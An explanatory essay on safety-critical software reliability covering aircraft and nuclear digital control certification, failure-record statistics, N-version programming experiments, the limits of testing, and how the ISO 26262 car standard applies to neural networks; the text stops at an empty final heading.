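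When Boeing developed the 777, a large twin-engined aircraft for long routes, existing rules would have required airlines to have two years of experience before flying it three hours from an airport. Airbus was selling a four-engined rival with no such restriction. Boeing did not want to wait, and proposed to replace service experience with tests. It ran an engine through 3,000 cycles of starting, working at high power and stopping, put an aircraft through 1,000 flight cycles, and made eight three-hour diversions on one engine. The FAA also required Boeing to show that the design prevented problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft. Pilots' representatives were sceptical, and European regulators at first allowed only two-hour diversions, but the FAA approved the 777 for three hours in May 1995. In 2003 a 777 flew for 177 minutes on one engine over the Pacific and landed safely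 in Hawaii.

DeSantis thinks the tests worked because engineers had watched many new jet engines enter service and knew what usually went wrong. They had much less such experience with the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's next twin-engine jet, the 787. The FAA knew in 2007 that these batteries could overheat uncontrollably more easily than older types, and it set special conditions for them. The 787 entered service in 2011. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked aircraft that had made 22 flights, and nine days later another failed in the air.

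All Nippon Airways, the largest operator of the 787, had replaced ten batteries in the months before the fires, five of them after the main battery showed an unexpectedly low charge. Regulators grounded all fifty aircraft. Boeing separated the battery's cells better, narrowed the charging limits and put the battery in a steel box, vented to the outside, that is meant to contain a fire whatever the cause. The 787 returned to service that April, although nobody had found out what started the fires.

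## Operating records of digital control in nuclear plants and cockpits

Service records reveal less about digital control than about jet engines. Airlines notice when an engine stops, but an error in a nuclear plant's protection software can go undetected for decades because the conditions that trigger it may never arise. Light aircraft have enough accidents to compare those with and without digital displays, but owners who bought the displays also tended to make different kinds of flights, which could explain a difference in accident rates.

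### From circuits to programs

In an analog protection channel, amplifiers and filters clean up the sensor's signal before a circuit compares it with a fixed limit. Each circuit normally handles one measurement and does one job. According to *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in June 2026, analog circuits often share little more than cable routes and power supplies.

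In a digital system, circuit boards send the readings over shared data links to computers, and each computer may do the work of many circuits. One error can disable every channel running the same software. A fault can also spread from one function to another, because functions that used to have separate circuits now share a processor. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) calls the loss of redundant digital units an internal common-cause failure. It calls a digital failure external if it affects several plant systems or the operators' actions. Redundancy calculations were not meant to cover external failures, so risk analysts have to model explicitly how a digital failure affects those systems and actions.

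Testing also reveals less about software than about analog circuits. If an analog circuit responds correctly at 300 and 310 degrees, an engineer can reasonably expect it to respond correctly at 305. The National Research Council pointed out in 1997 that engineers can't assume this of software, because a program can behave quite differently for two almost identical inputs.

The Turkey Point plant in Florida had installed computers that start emergency equipment in the right order. Like many digital systems, they could automatically test themselves for faults. In 1994 the plant reported a software error introduced by this self-test feature. If a real emergency signal arrived 15 seconds or more after certain tests began, the system could fail to respond to it.

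### The 1997 review

According to the National Research Council's study committee, analog systems had performed satisfactorily, and the main worry was that they were ageing while manufacturers stopped supplying parts. Nearly all of the 109 US reactors already had some digital components, and early installations had reduced unplanned shutdowns. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was reviewing large upgrades one at a time. Some utilities told the committee that they allowed six months to a year and up to several million dollars for the review of a major change, though the commission's staff disputed those figures.

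The committee distinguished two kinds of diversity:

- Design diversity uses units that do the same job but have different internal designs. Two programs might calculate the same temperature limit by different methods.
- Functional diversity uses units that do different jobs, such as monitoring temperature and monitoring the ratio of power to coolant flow.

The Council explained that engineers had good reasons for using mostly identical units in analog plants, but these reasons don't apply to software errors. Different designs would have made the hardware more complicated, and analog parts were believed to fail in fairly predictable and obvious ways. Engineers could also often choose how a part would fail, for example by designing a valve to fail open.

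The committee accepted much of the NRC's approach. It agreed that applicants should assume a common-mode software failure can happen and provide some diverse means of coping with it. It also thought engineers could assess functional diversity in digital systems much as they did in analog ones, provided they checked that the software had not introduced new ways to fail.

The committee's main objection was to the NRC's draft guidelines on how much diversity was enough. The guidelines would have accepted two digital systems doing the same job if they came from different vendors, which the committee called "nameplate" diversity. But computers from different vendors often contain the same processor or operating system, and experiments had shown that separately written programs can contain related errors.

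The committee gave an example from mathematics software. In 1990 a mathematician used a well-known program to integrate the square root of (x + 1/x − 2) from 0 to 1. The answer is 4/3, but the program gave −4/3, which is impossible because the function is never negative. Other users then tried the problem on four more packages, and three made the same mistake. Separate teams, some in different countries, had written the programs in different languages.

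The committee therefore advised the NRC not to rely on different programming languages, design approaches, teams or vendors when two systems do the same job. It preferred functional diversity, along with different hardware and operating systems. It claimed only that nobody could assume separately written programs would fail independently, not that they always fail together.

An inspector also could not compare two programs to check that they go wrong on different inputs. The inspector would have to know where each program goes wrong, and the programmers could then simply correct the errors. The FAA had reached a similar position on aircraft software. It usually counted dissimilar programs only as protection beyond the normal development requirements, because nobody could measure how much their failures would differ.

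The committee also warned that neither testing alone nor a good record in another application could establish that software was safe.

The committee could not fully agree on whether to assign a probability to software failure. Some engineers argue that software cannot fail at random, since the same inputs and internal state always produce the same result. Others reply that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures look random from outside. The committee agreed that a risk analysis should include a rough probability of software failure. But one member, Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, rejected the conclusion that testing and expert judgement could put bounds on that probability.

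### The regulator's policy from 1993 to 2026

Regulators had worried about common-cause failures since the mid-1960s, long before most protection systems contained software. In 1993, the NRC adopted its policy on digital systems, which required diverse backups. The backups did not have to be safety-grade, which mattered because safety-grade equipment could cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent.

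The policy changed little for thirty years. NRC staff confirmed in 2018 that it was still appropriate, and in January 2021 the agency issued guidance that allowed simpler analyses for less important systems. That August the agency approved a digital upgrade to the computers that help protect the reactor core at Waterford 3 in Louisiana.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the Commission to let applicants leave out the diverse automatic backup, even for the most important systems, if a risk analysis convincingly supported doing so. The staff thought that digital design and risk assessment had matured enough to allow this, but said there was still too little experience to establish how likely a digital common-cause failure was.

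These positions are compatible because the staff wanted applicants to use a bounding calculation, which replaces the unknown probability with a deliberately pessimistic one. In an invented example, an event that requires the digital system happens once in 1,000 years, and the analyst assumes that the software always fails when needed. If the operators and other equipment would still prevent core damage 999 times in 1,000, the software failure leads to core damage once in a million years. If they would succeed only 19 times in 20, the figure is once in 20,000 years, and the case for leaving out a diverse backup is much weaker. The calculation still depends on good estimates of everything except the software's failure rate.

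The Commission approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. The revised text, set out in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), still requires applicants to consider common-cause failures. But they may now show that a failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it would not add significantly to the plant's risk. They must provide a diverse backup only if the failure is significant and their other measures are inadequate.

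The Commission was more flexible than its staff about the controls in the main control room. The 1993 policy required displays and manual controls independent of the digital safety system. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to apply risk analysis to this requirement too. The staff considered that impractical because operators without independent controls could not take over if the digital system failed. The Commission kept the requirement but let applicants propose a different approach for a plant with a "commensurate level of safety".

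The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued guidance in May 2024 for reviewing applications under the new policy. In December 2025 it proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the main engineering standard for nuclear safety systems, according to PRIA's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes* (2025). The regulations still referred to the 1991 edition when Dorman wrote. In March 2026 the agency released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

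The basic requirement to defend against common-cause software failures has therefore lasted more than thirty years, but applicants now have more ways to meet it. The 2023 change followed from a view that other methods could keep the consequences of such failures acceptable, not from evidence that the failures are rare.

### Counting digital failures

Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC tried to find out whether operating experience could supply the missing probabilities. Liu and colleagues began with the reports that US plants must send the NRC about significant events. A keyword search of the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 found 206 candidates. Manual review left 43 that involved digital control, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software.

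Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6 per cent of the total. Most shutdowns of this kind are a nuisance rather than a failure of protection, but they put stress on the plant and require its safety systems to work.

The researchers also examined an industry database that includes less serious events. From 2,104 records between 1997 and 2023, they identified 636 possible digital failures. The NRC's June 2026 report summarises earlier studies that also counted such events.

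| Period | Source of the records | Digital events | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | Reports to the regulator | 79 | 30 software, 25 operator interface, 15 electromagnetic interference, 9 random component failures |
| 1987–2006 | Regulatory and industry reports | 322 | 49 in safety-related systems, 273 in others |
| 2005–2016 | Reports to the regulator | 97 | 18 possible or confirmed common-cause failures |
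| 2016–2023 | Reports to the regulator | 43 | 23 hardware, 20 software |
| 1997–2023 | Industry database | 636 | 489 hardware, 178 software, including 31 that were both |

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) study of 1987–2006 is the most informative about common-cause failure. In 27 of the 49 safety-related events, redundant channels had the same defect. Yet EPRI found no case in which a common-cause failure had disabled a whole safety system. The only potential common-cause failure in software involved a self-testing feature, apparently the one at Turkey Point, that could have blocked emergency signals. Operators could have started the equipment by hand.

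Shared defects were thus common, but the record contains no complete failures. That is only partly reassuring, because safety systems seldom have to respond to a real emergency. The record is consistent with the regulator's assumption that complete failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often to expect them.

Redundancy also failed in ways that are easy to overlook. At one plant, a faulty communication hub prevented a backup processor from taking over, and the turbine shut down. At another, engineers discovered years after installation that relays controlling the emergency diesel generators contained software. They had unknowingly introduced a possible common-cause failure into the plant's backup power supply.

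### Why these counts do not give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the devices' total operating hours or, for a shutdown system, the number of times it was needed. Neither database consistently records these figures or even the model of the failed device.

The United States had roughly 95 operating reactors between 2016 and 2023, so 43 reports amount to about one per reactor every 18 years. This is the rate at which plants report digital trouble. An engineer can't use it to predict the failure of a particular controller, because one reactor may have a few digital recorders and another a digital protection system.

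Better records would still not be enough to measure the probability of the rarest failures. The 19 digital shutdowns imply a total of about 340 unexpected shutdowns. Suppose, generously, that all of them had tested a digital protection system and every system had worked. The probability of failure could still be as high as about 1 in 110, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The invented four-channel system near the start of this account had a calculated failure probability of about four in a million, which this much operating experience could not come close to confirming.

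The share of reports that involved digital equipment rose from 1.37 per cent in 2016 to 5.56 per cent in 2023, but a share can rise without any increase in failures. If plants filed five digital reports every year while the total number of reports fell from 300 to 100, the digital share would triple, from 1.7 to 5 per cent. Plants have also been replacing analog equipment with digital, so the share could grow even if each digital device became more reliable. The numbers are small too, with 43 digital reports in eight years, or about five a year.

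In the industry database, by contrast, the annual count of digital failures peaked at 57 in 2001 and later mostly stayed between 19 and 37. If plants were adding digital equipment during those years, a stable count would suggest that each device was failing less often. But without the number of devices, this is as speculative as the pessimistic reading of the rising share.

Causes are even less well documented. The database gives no known cause for 433 of the 489 hardware events (88.5 per cent) and 109 of the 178 software events (61.2 per cent). Hardware events outnumber software events by almost three to one overall, but among events with a known cause, 69 involve software and only 56 involve hardware. Counting only those events would make software look like the larger problem, perhaps only because technicians can replace a failed circuit board without finding out why it failed.

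The categories depend on the analyst too. A second analysis of digital failures from 1990 to 1993 counted 62 events, where the first had counted 79, and attributed 5 to electromagnetic interference rather than 15. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases in their study required judgement, and they do not report how often different reviewers agreed.

Failure databases also omit most of the benefits of digital control. EPRI noted anecdotal evidence that digital control of feedwater, the water a plant turns into steam, had greatly improved reliability. Its dataset contained several common-cause failures in these systems but hardly any record of the shutdowns the systems had prevented, so the dataset alone could make a successful upgrade look like a mistake.

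Liu and colleagues recommend using the records to identify the failures that risk models should include, such as frozen processors, lost communications and incorrect outputs. To calculate failure rates, plants would need to start recording the type of device, its hours of use and the cause of each failure.

### Digital displays in light aircraft

Light aircraft provide a comparison with better records of use. A conventional instrument panel has separate dials for readings such as speed, height and attitude. A "glass cockpit" shows the same information on one or two electronic screens, often with maps and weather. By 2006 more than 90 per cent of new piston-engined light aircraft had glass cockpits.

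The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, compared light aircraft with glass cockpits to those with conventional instruments in *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010). It studied 8,364 single-engine piston aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, and their accidents from 2002 to 2008. It calculated accident rates using estimates of flying hours from an FAA survey.

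| | Conventional panel | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents | 141 | 125 |
| Fatal accidents | 23 | 39 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 16% | 31% |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

Aircraft with glass cockpits had a lower total accident rate than those with conventional cockpits, but their fatal accident rate was more than twice as high. About 31 per cent of accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft were fatal, compared with 16 per cent in conventional ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because a gap this large would arise only about four times in a thousand if accidents in both groups were equally likely to be fatal.

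But the two groups of aircraft were used differently. Accidents in conventional aircraft more often involved lessons, short flights and two pilots, while those in glass-cockpit aircraft more often involved personal or business trips, longer distances, instrument flight plans and a pilot flying alone. A student who lands too hard may damage the aircraft without being hurt, whereas a pilot who loses control in cloud on a long trip is much more likely to die. These differences could explain why glass-cockpit aircraft had a lower total accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate.

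Pilots who had accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft generally had more flying experience and higher qualifications than those who had accidents in aircraft with conventional instruments. This makes the result harder to dismiss, because they might have been expected to be safer. The Board concluded that the new displays had not significantly improved safety, but it did not show that the displays caused the additional deaths.

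The Board's advice concentrated on training. A pilot who understood one set of round dials could understand most others, but electronic displays varied between manufacturers and could fail in unfamiliar ways. For example, a blocked air-pressure tube affects particular dials on a conventional panel. In a glass cockpit, software processes the measurement first, and how it handles bad data depends on the design. The Board wanted manufacturers to explain such failures in their manuals.

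The Board also asked the FAA to cover electronic displays in pilots' written tests and to require training suited to the equipment in each aircraft. An instructor can imitate a broken dial by covering it, but many electronic failures are difficult or unsafe to imitate in flight, so the Board recommended greater use of simulators. Conventional panels had been similar enough for pilots to change aircraft with little extra instruction, much as Navy pilots had done with piston aircraft.

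### When equipment, users and uses change together

An invented example shows how much the type of flying could matter. Suppose lessons have 0.3 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours and personal trips have 1.2, whichever panel the aircraft has. If conventional aircraft spend 80 per cent of their hours on lessons and glass-cockpit aircraft spend 20 per cent, their overall fatal rates are:

Conventional: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.48

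Glass cockpit: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.02

The glass-cockpit rate is more than twice as high even though the displays have no effect. The real difference may have other causes, but overall rates cannot rule this one out. To separate the explanations, investigators would need flying hours for each type of panel, broken down by flight purpose, weather and pilot experience.

Nuclear records have the same problem. More than half of the 636 digital failures in the industry database affected radiation monitors or plant process computers, which mainly provide information. If we compared these with failures of analog shutdown circuits, we couldn't tell whether a difference came from the technology or from what the equipment does.

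Comparing the same plant before and after an upgrade would be more informative, because the reactor and the control system's job would stay the same. For a digital feedwater upgrade, an analyst could compare the number of feedwater-related shutdowns per year under the old and new controls, then repeat this at many plants. But an upgrade also replaces worn parts and usually brings new training, which might explain some of any improvement.

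## Experiments on redundancy and testing when hardware gives way to software

In the 1980s, researchers ran experiments to find out whether redundancy protects against programming mistakes as it does against worn parts. They gave several programs the same inputs and counted how often the programs failed together. Nobody can make this kind of comparison with a reactor's history, because it can't be rerun with different controls. The researchers also asked whether a long test without failures, a traditional way to show that hardware is reliable, could show that software was safe enough for an airliner.

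### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on only about three inputs in a million. Some supporters hoped voting would make up for less testing of each version, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

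John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checks radar data against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Another team had already used the task in an experiment, which helped Knight and Leveson remove ambiguities from the specification. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

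Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1 per cent, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused joint failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

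About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, and found no ambiguity in the specification that could explain them.

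### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programmers working in complete isolation can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, if some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use, this becomes

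P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

In an invented example, one input in 100 is hard, and one programmer in ten gets it wrong. Nobody gets the other inputs wrong.

- A single program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000.
- Independence predicts that two programs fail together on one input in a million.
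- They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

If the first program fails on an input, that input is a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing on it is one in ten instead of one in 1,000.

Voting still helps in this example. A majority of three programs fails on about 2.8 inputs in 10,000, so the vote is 3.6 times as reliable as a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would be more than 300 times as reliable.

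Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they tried several plausible patterns. Under one pattern, reaching a failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions of the program, compared with five if versions failed independently. If more than half of all programmers would get some input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

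### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiment that had published failure rates, and that nobody had shown that a better process reduces joint failures. In a later study of eight programs, Leveson and a colleague found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

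The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, which found very few identical faults. But the experiment counted faults, not joint failures, and two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that the experiment's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs were hardly diverse.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed versions produce similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable answer has failed too. Joseph's point holds for systems that can stop safely, but not for one that has to keep working. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed, because the crew could land without it. Swedish railway software turned the signals red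 when its versions disagreed.

A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then repeated the test on 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the same conclusion in its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

### What diverse versions can still achieve

Knight and Leveson's reply also includes average failure rates for single programs and for groups of three:

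| Experiment | Programs | Average failure rate, one version | Average failure rate, three versions | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | About 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| Kelly | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |

If the versions in the first experiment had failed independently, the three-version failure rate would have been about 0.000001, roughly one-fortieth of the actual rate. The actual rate was still a substantial, 18-fold improvement. Kelly's programs gained little, but the test inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

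Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that the known experiments show that diverse software is more reliable "on average" than a single version. But six of Knight and Leveson's programs never failed, so no vote could have done better than any one of them, although nobody could have picked them out in advance. A company might also do better to spend the cost of three versions on improving one, and few experiments have compared the two approaches.

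Airbus uses diversity in its fly-by-wire controls, in which computers move the control surfaces by electrical signals. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the system must not send wrong signals and must remain available. Disconnecting a suspect computer meets the first requirement, but the aircraft then needs another that still works. *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture* describes five computers, any one of which can run the control software. The primary and secondary computers have different processors from different manufacturers. Different teams write the software for each channel in different programming languages, and the secondary software is simpler because it provides only the critical functions.

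The simpler software is probably the most valuable of these differences. It has fewer places where faults can occur, and because it does less, it may fail on different inputs than the more complex software. Airbus has no comparable fleet in which each aircraft's computers are all identical, so we can't tell from its safety record how much diversity contributed.

Cost long confined N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are trying it again because AI-written code is cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and finds that groups of AI-written programs that vote on the output are more reliable on average than single programs. As with programs written by students, the question is whether the AI-written programs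 tend to fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes examining the faults by hand as well as counting joint failures, because failures that look different can have the same cause.

### How long a failure-free test would have to run

Aviation regulators want each critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than about once per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this target is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

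Suppose a program runs for t hours under realistic conditions without failing. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is exp(−λt). To have 95 per cent confidence, the tester rules out every rate that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate that remains is given by

exp(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

For a rate of one per billion hours, t has to be about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

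Even the fleet's whole service life would be too short to show that the target had been met. Littlewood and Strigini's figures imply about 100 million flight hours in 30 years. If no failure occurred in that time, the airline could conclude only that the failure rate was below about three per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target.

Hardware engineers avoid such long tests by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts, but Knight and Leveson's result undermines that calculation for software.

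### Two arguments that testing cannot be enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways to shorten the test. One idea was to track how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and extrapolate. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first bug was removed to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

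Voting could let testers infer a very low system failure rate from the failure rates of individual versions, which are easy to measure, but only if the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, or about once every 12 days. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about once in 100 million hours, but without independence the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

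To rely on the better figure, engineers would have to show that joint failures are extremely rare, which again requires an impossibly long test. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be about a thousand times as frequent as independence predicts, but a 100-year test would most likely produce none. Experiments can therefore disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often but can't confirm it for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment.

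Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. Testers therefore need to see a program run for a billion hours without failing before they can give it an even chance of running for another billion.

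Littlewood and Strigini differed from Butler and Finelli in what they recommended. They thought software should have to meet numerical targets wherever the rest of a system does, and that people should admit when they can't show that a target has been met. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. Strigini (2025) acknowledged that scheduled air travel has nevertheless been remarkably safe. Good practice may well be part of the reason, but a safe record doesn't show that any particular program met a numerical target.

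### Ways around the limit

A tester may already have some confidence in a developer with a good record, but that record would have to be very long to make up for the limits of testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the chance of failure on the next use is still one in twelve.

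A formal proof can cover every input, including those that no test has tried. Butler favoured proof, and in *Design for Validation* he and Johnson recommend designing systems so that such proofs are manageable. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that proof tools had improved but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

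They also observe that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a method that uses this difference. Suppose a complicated program fails on one demand in 10,000, and its backup is so simple that there is only a one in 100 chance that it contains any fault. Both can fail together only if the backup has a fault, so the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Multiplying the two numbers doesn't require the programs to tend to fail on different inputs, because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on the input. But the assessor must justify each number on separate grounds.

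Another solution is to rely less on the software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, British nuclear guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the same rule of three, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, which is feasible for many systems. Separate protection then has to provide the rest of the safety. Targets still rose despite the limit. By 2011 a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier.

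Testers can also run many copies at once. Three billion hours of testing would take 34 years on 10,000 machines and about four months on a million simulated ones. Identical copies add evidence only if they receive different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the automatic checker can recognise a wrong answer. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often cite their paper for one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

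### What the experimenters could and could not control

Knight and Leveson knew how many inputs each program had received and what the right answers were, so they could compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. Failure reports from nuclear plants do not include this information. Their million test inputs all represented unusual events. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a real system would take about 20 years to encounter a million of them.

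Twenty-one of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. It is unclear which way this biased the result. Professionals would probably make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes might be the subtle ones that many people make. Knight and Leveson suspected that students' errors were, if anything, more random than professionals'. Their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

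The programs' small size is a more serious limitation. They were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, while real control systems can have millions, and many faults in large systems occur where components connect. The experiment also covered only one problem, so engineers cannot apply the tenfold excess of joint failures elsewhere.

Knight and Leveson had also corrected the specification before the students saw it. They needed to do this to isolate programming errors, but it excluded the faulty requirements that Leveson blames for almost all software accidents. If the specification had been wrong, all 27 programs could have agreed on the wrong answer, and the voter would have accepted it.

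## Comparing rulebooks: from hand-written software to trained neural networks

Knight and Leveson's students could work from a specification, but nobody can write a complete one for a car's pedestrian detector, because no set of rules picks out every pedestrian in every camera image. Developers instead train a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on labelled images. The safety standards for cars and aircraft assumed that people write software line by line, so engineers and regulators have had to work out which rules still make sense.

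### The car standard, method by method

ISO 26262 is the main standard for preventing accidents from malfunctioning electronics in cars. Its sixth part covers software and recommends dozens of methods, from naming conventions to formal proof. The strength of each recommendation depends on a risk grade from A to D.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, sorted the 34 methods for individual software components into three groups:

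- Some apply to a trained model unchanged, mostly because they ignore what is inside the component. A tester can try values at the edge of the permitted range without knowing how the component works.
- Others need adapting. In a walk-through, reviewers follow a program's logic step by step, which they can't do directly with a neural network.
- The rest make sense only for code. One rule forbids using the same variable name for several things, and a network has nothing that corresponds to it.

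About 40 per cent of the methods fell into the last group. Ten of the 34 methods are design principles for code, such as limiting the use of pointers, and these probably make up most of that group. Many such rules exist to help people understand a program and spot its errors. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each rule, so that developers could achieve it in other ways.

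A year later, in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed how every requirement in the software part would apply to a model trained on labelled examples, and proposed changes or additions where a requirement did not fit. The two main obstacles they found were that the task may have no complete specification and that people may be unable to understand the trained model.

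To estimate how much each obstacle matters, they calculated the share of the standard's methods that would still apply, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. Testing means running the software, and verification here means checking it by review or analysis.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an understandable model | 50% | 52% |
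| A specification, but no understandable model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems. A method has to work despite both, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods could still apply.

Methods for tolerating faults fared much better, because most of them don't depend on how a component works. For example, an ordinary program can use radar and other sensors to detect obstacles within 10 metres, and a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. Such a program could run alongside the network and keep the car safe even when the network is wrong, much as the Therac-20's independent circuits protected patients from its software. Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to use ordinary programming for any safety requirement they can specify completely.

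They also accepted redundant networks of different types, or with different training data, as a form of diversity. But the same images may well be hard for both networks, so engineers can't assume that the networks fail independently, just as they couldn't assume it of the students' programs.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed writing a partial specification where a complete one is impossible. A developer can state that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that moving the whole image one pixel to the right must not change the answer. They would also require the data to represent the full range of inputs and include more examples where a mistake would be dangerous. Developers would also have to check that the network passes its tests for the right reasons, because a detector that relied on the average brightness of an image might do well on the test images and fail on the road.

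ISO 26262 treats every failed test as serious, because programmers can correct every software error they know about. This rule suits trained networks poorly, because they normally get some test images wrong, and retraining to fix one mistake may introduce others. A network's mistakes are design faults, but developers have to keep them below an acceptable rate, as engineers do with random failures in hardware.

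### What followed for cars

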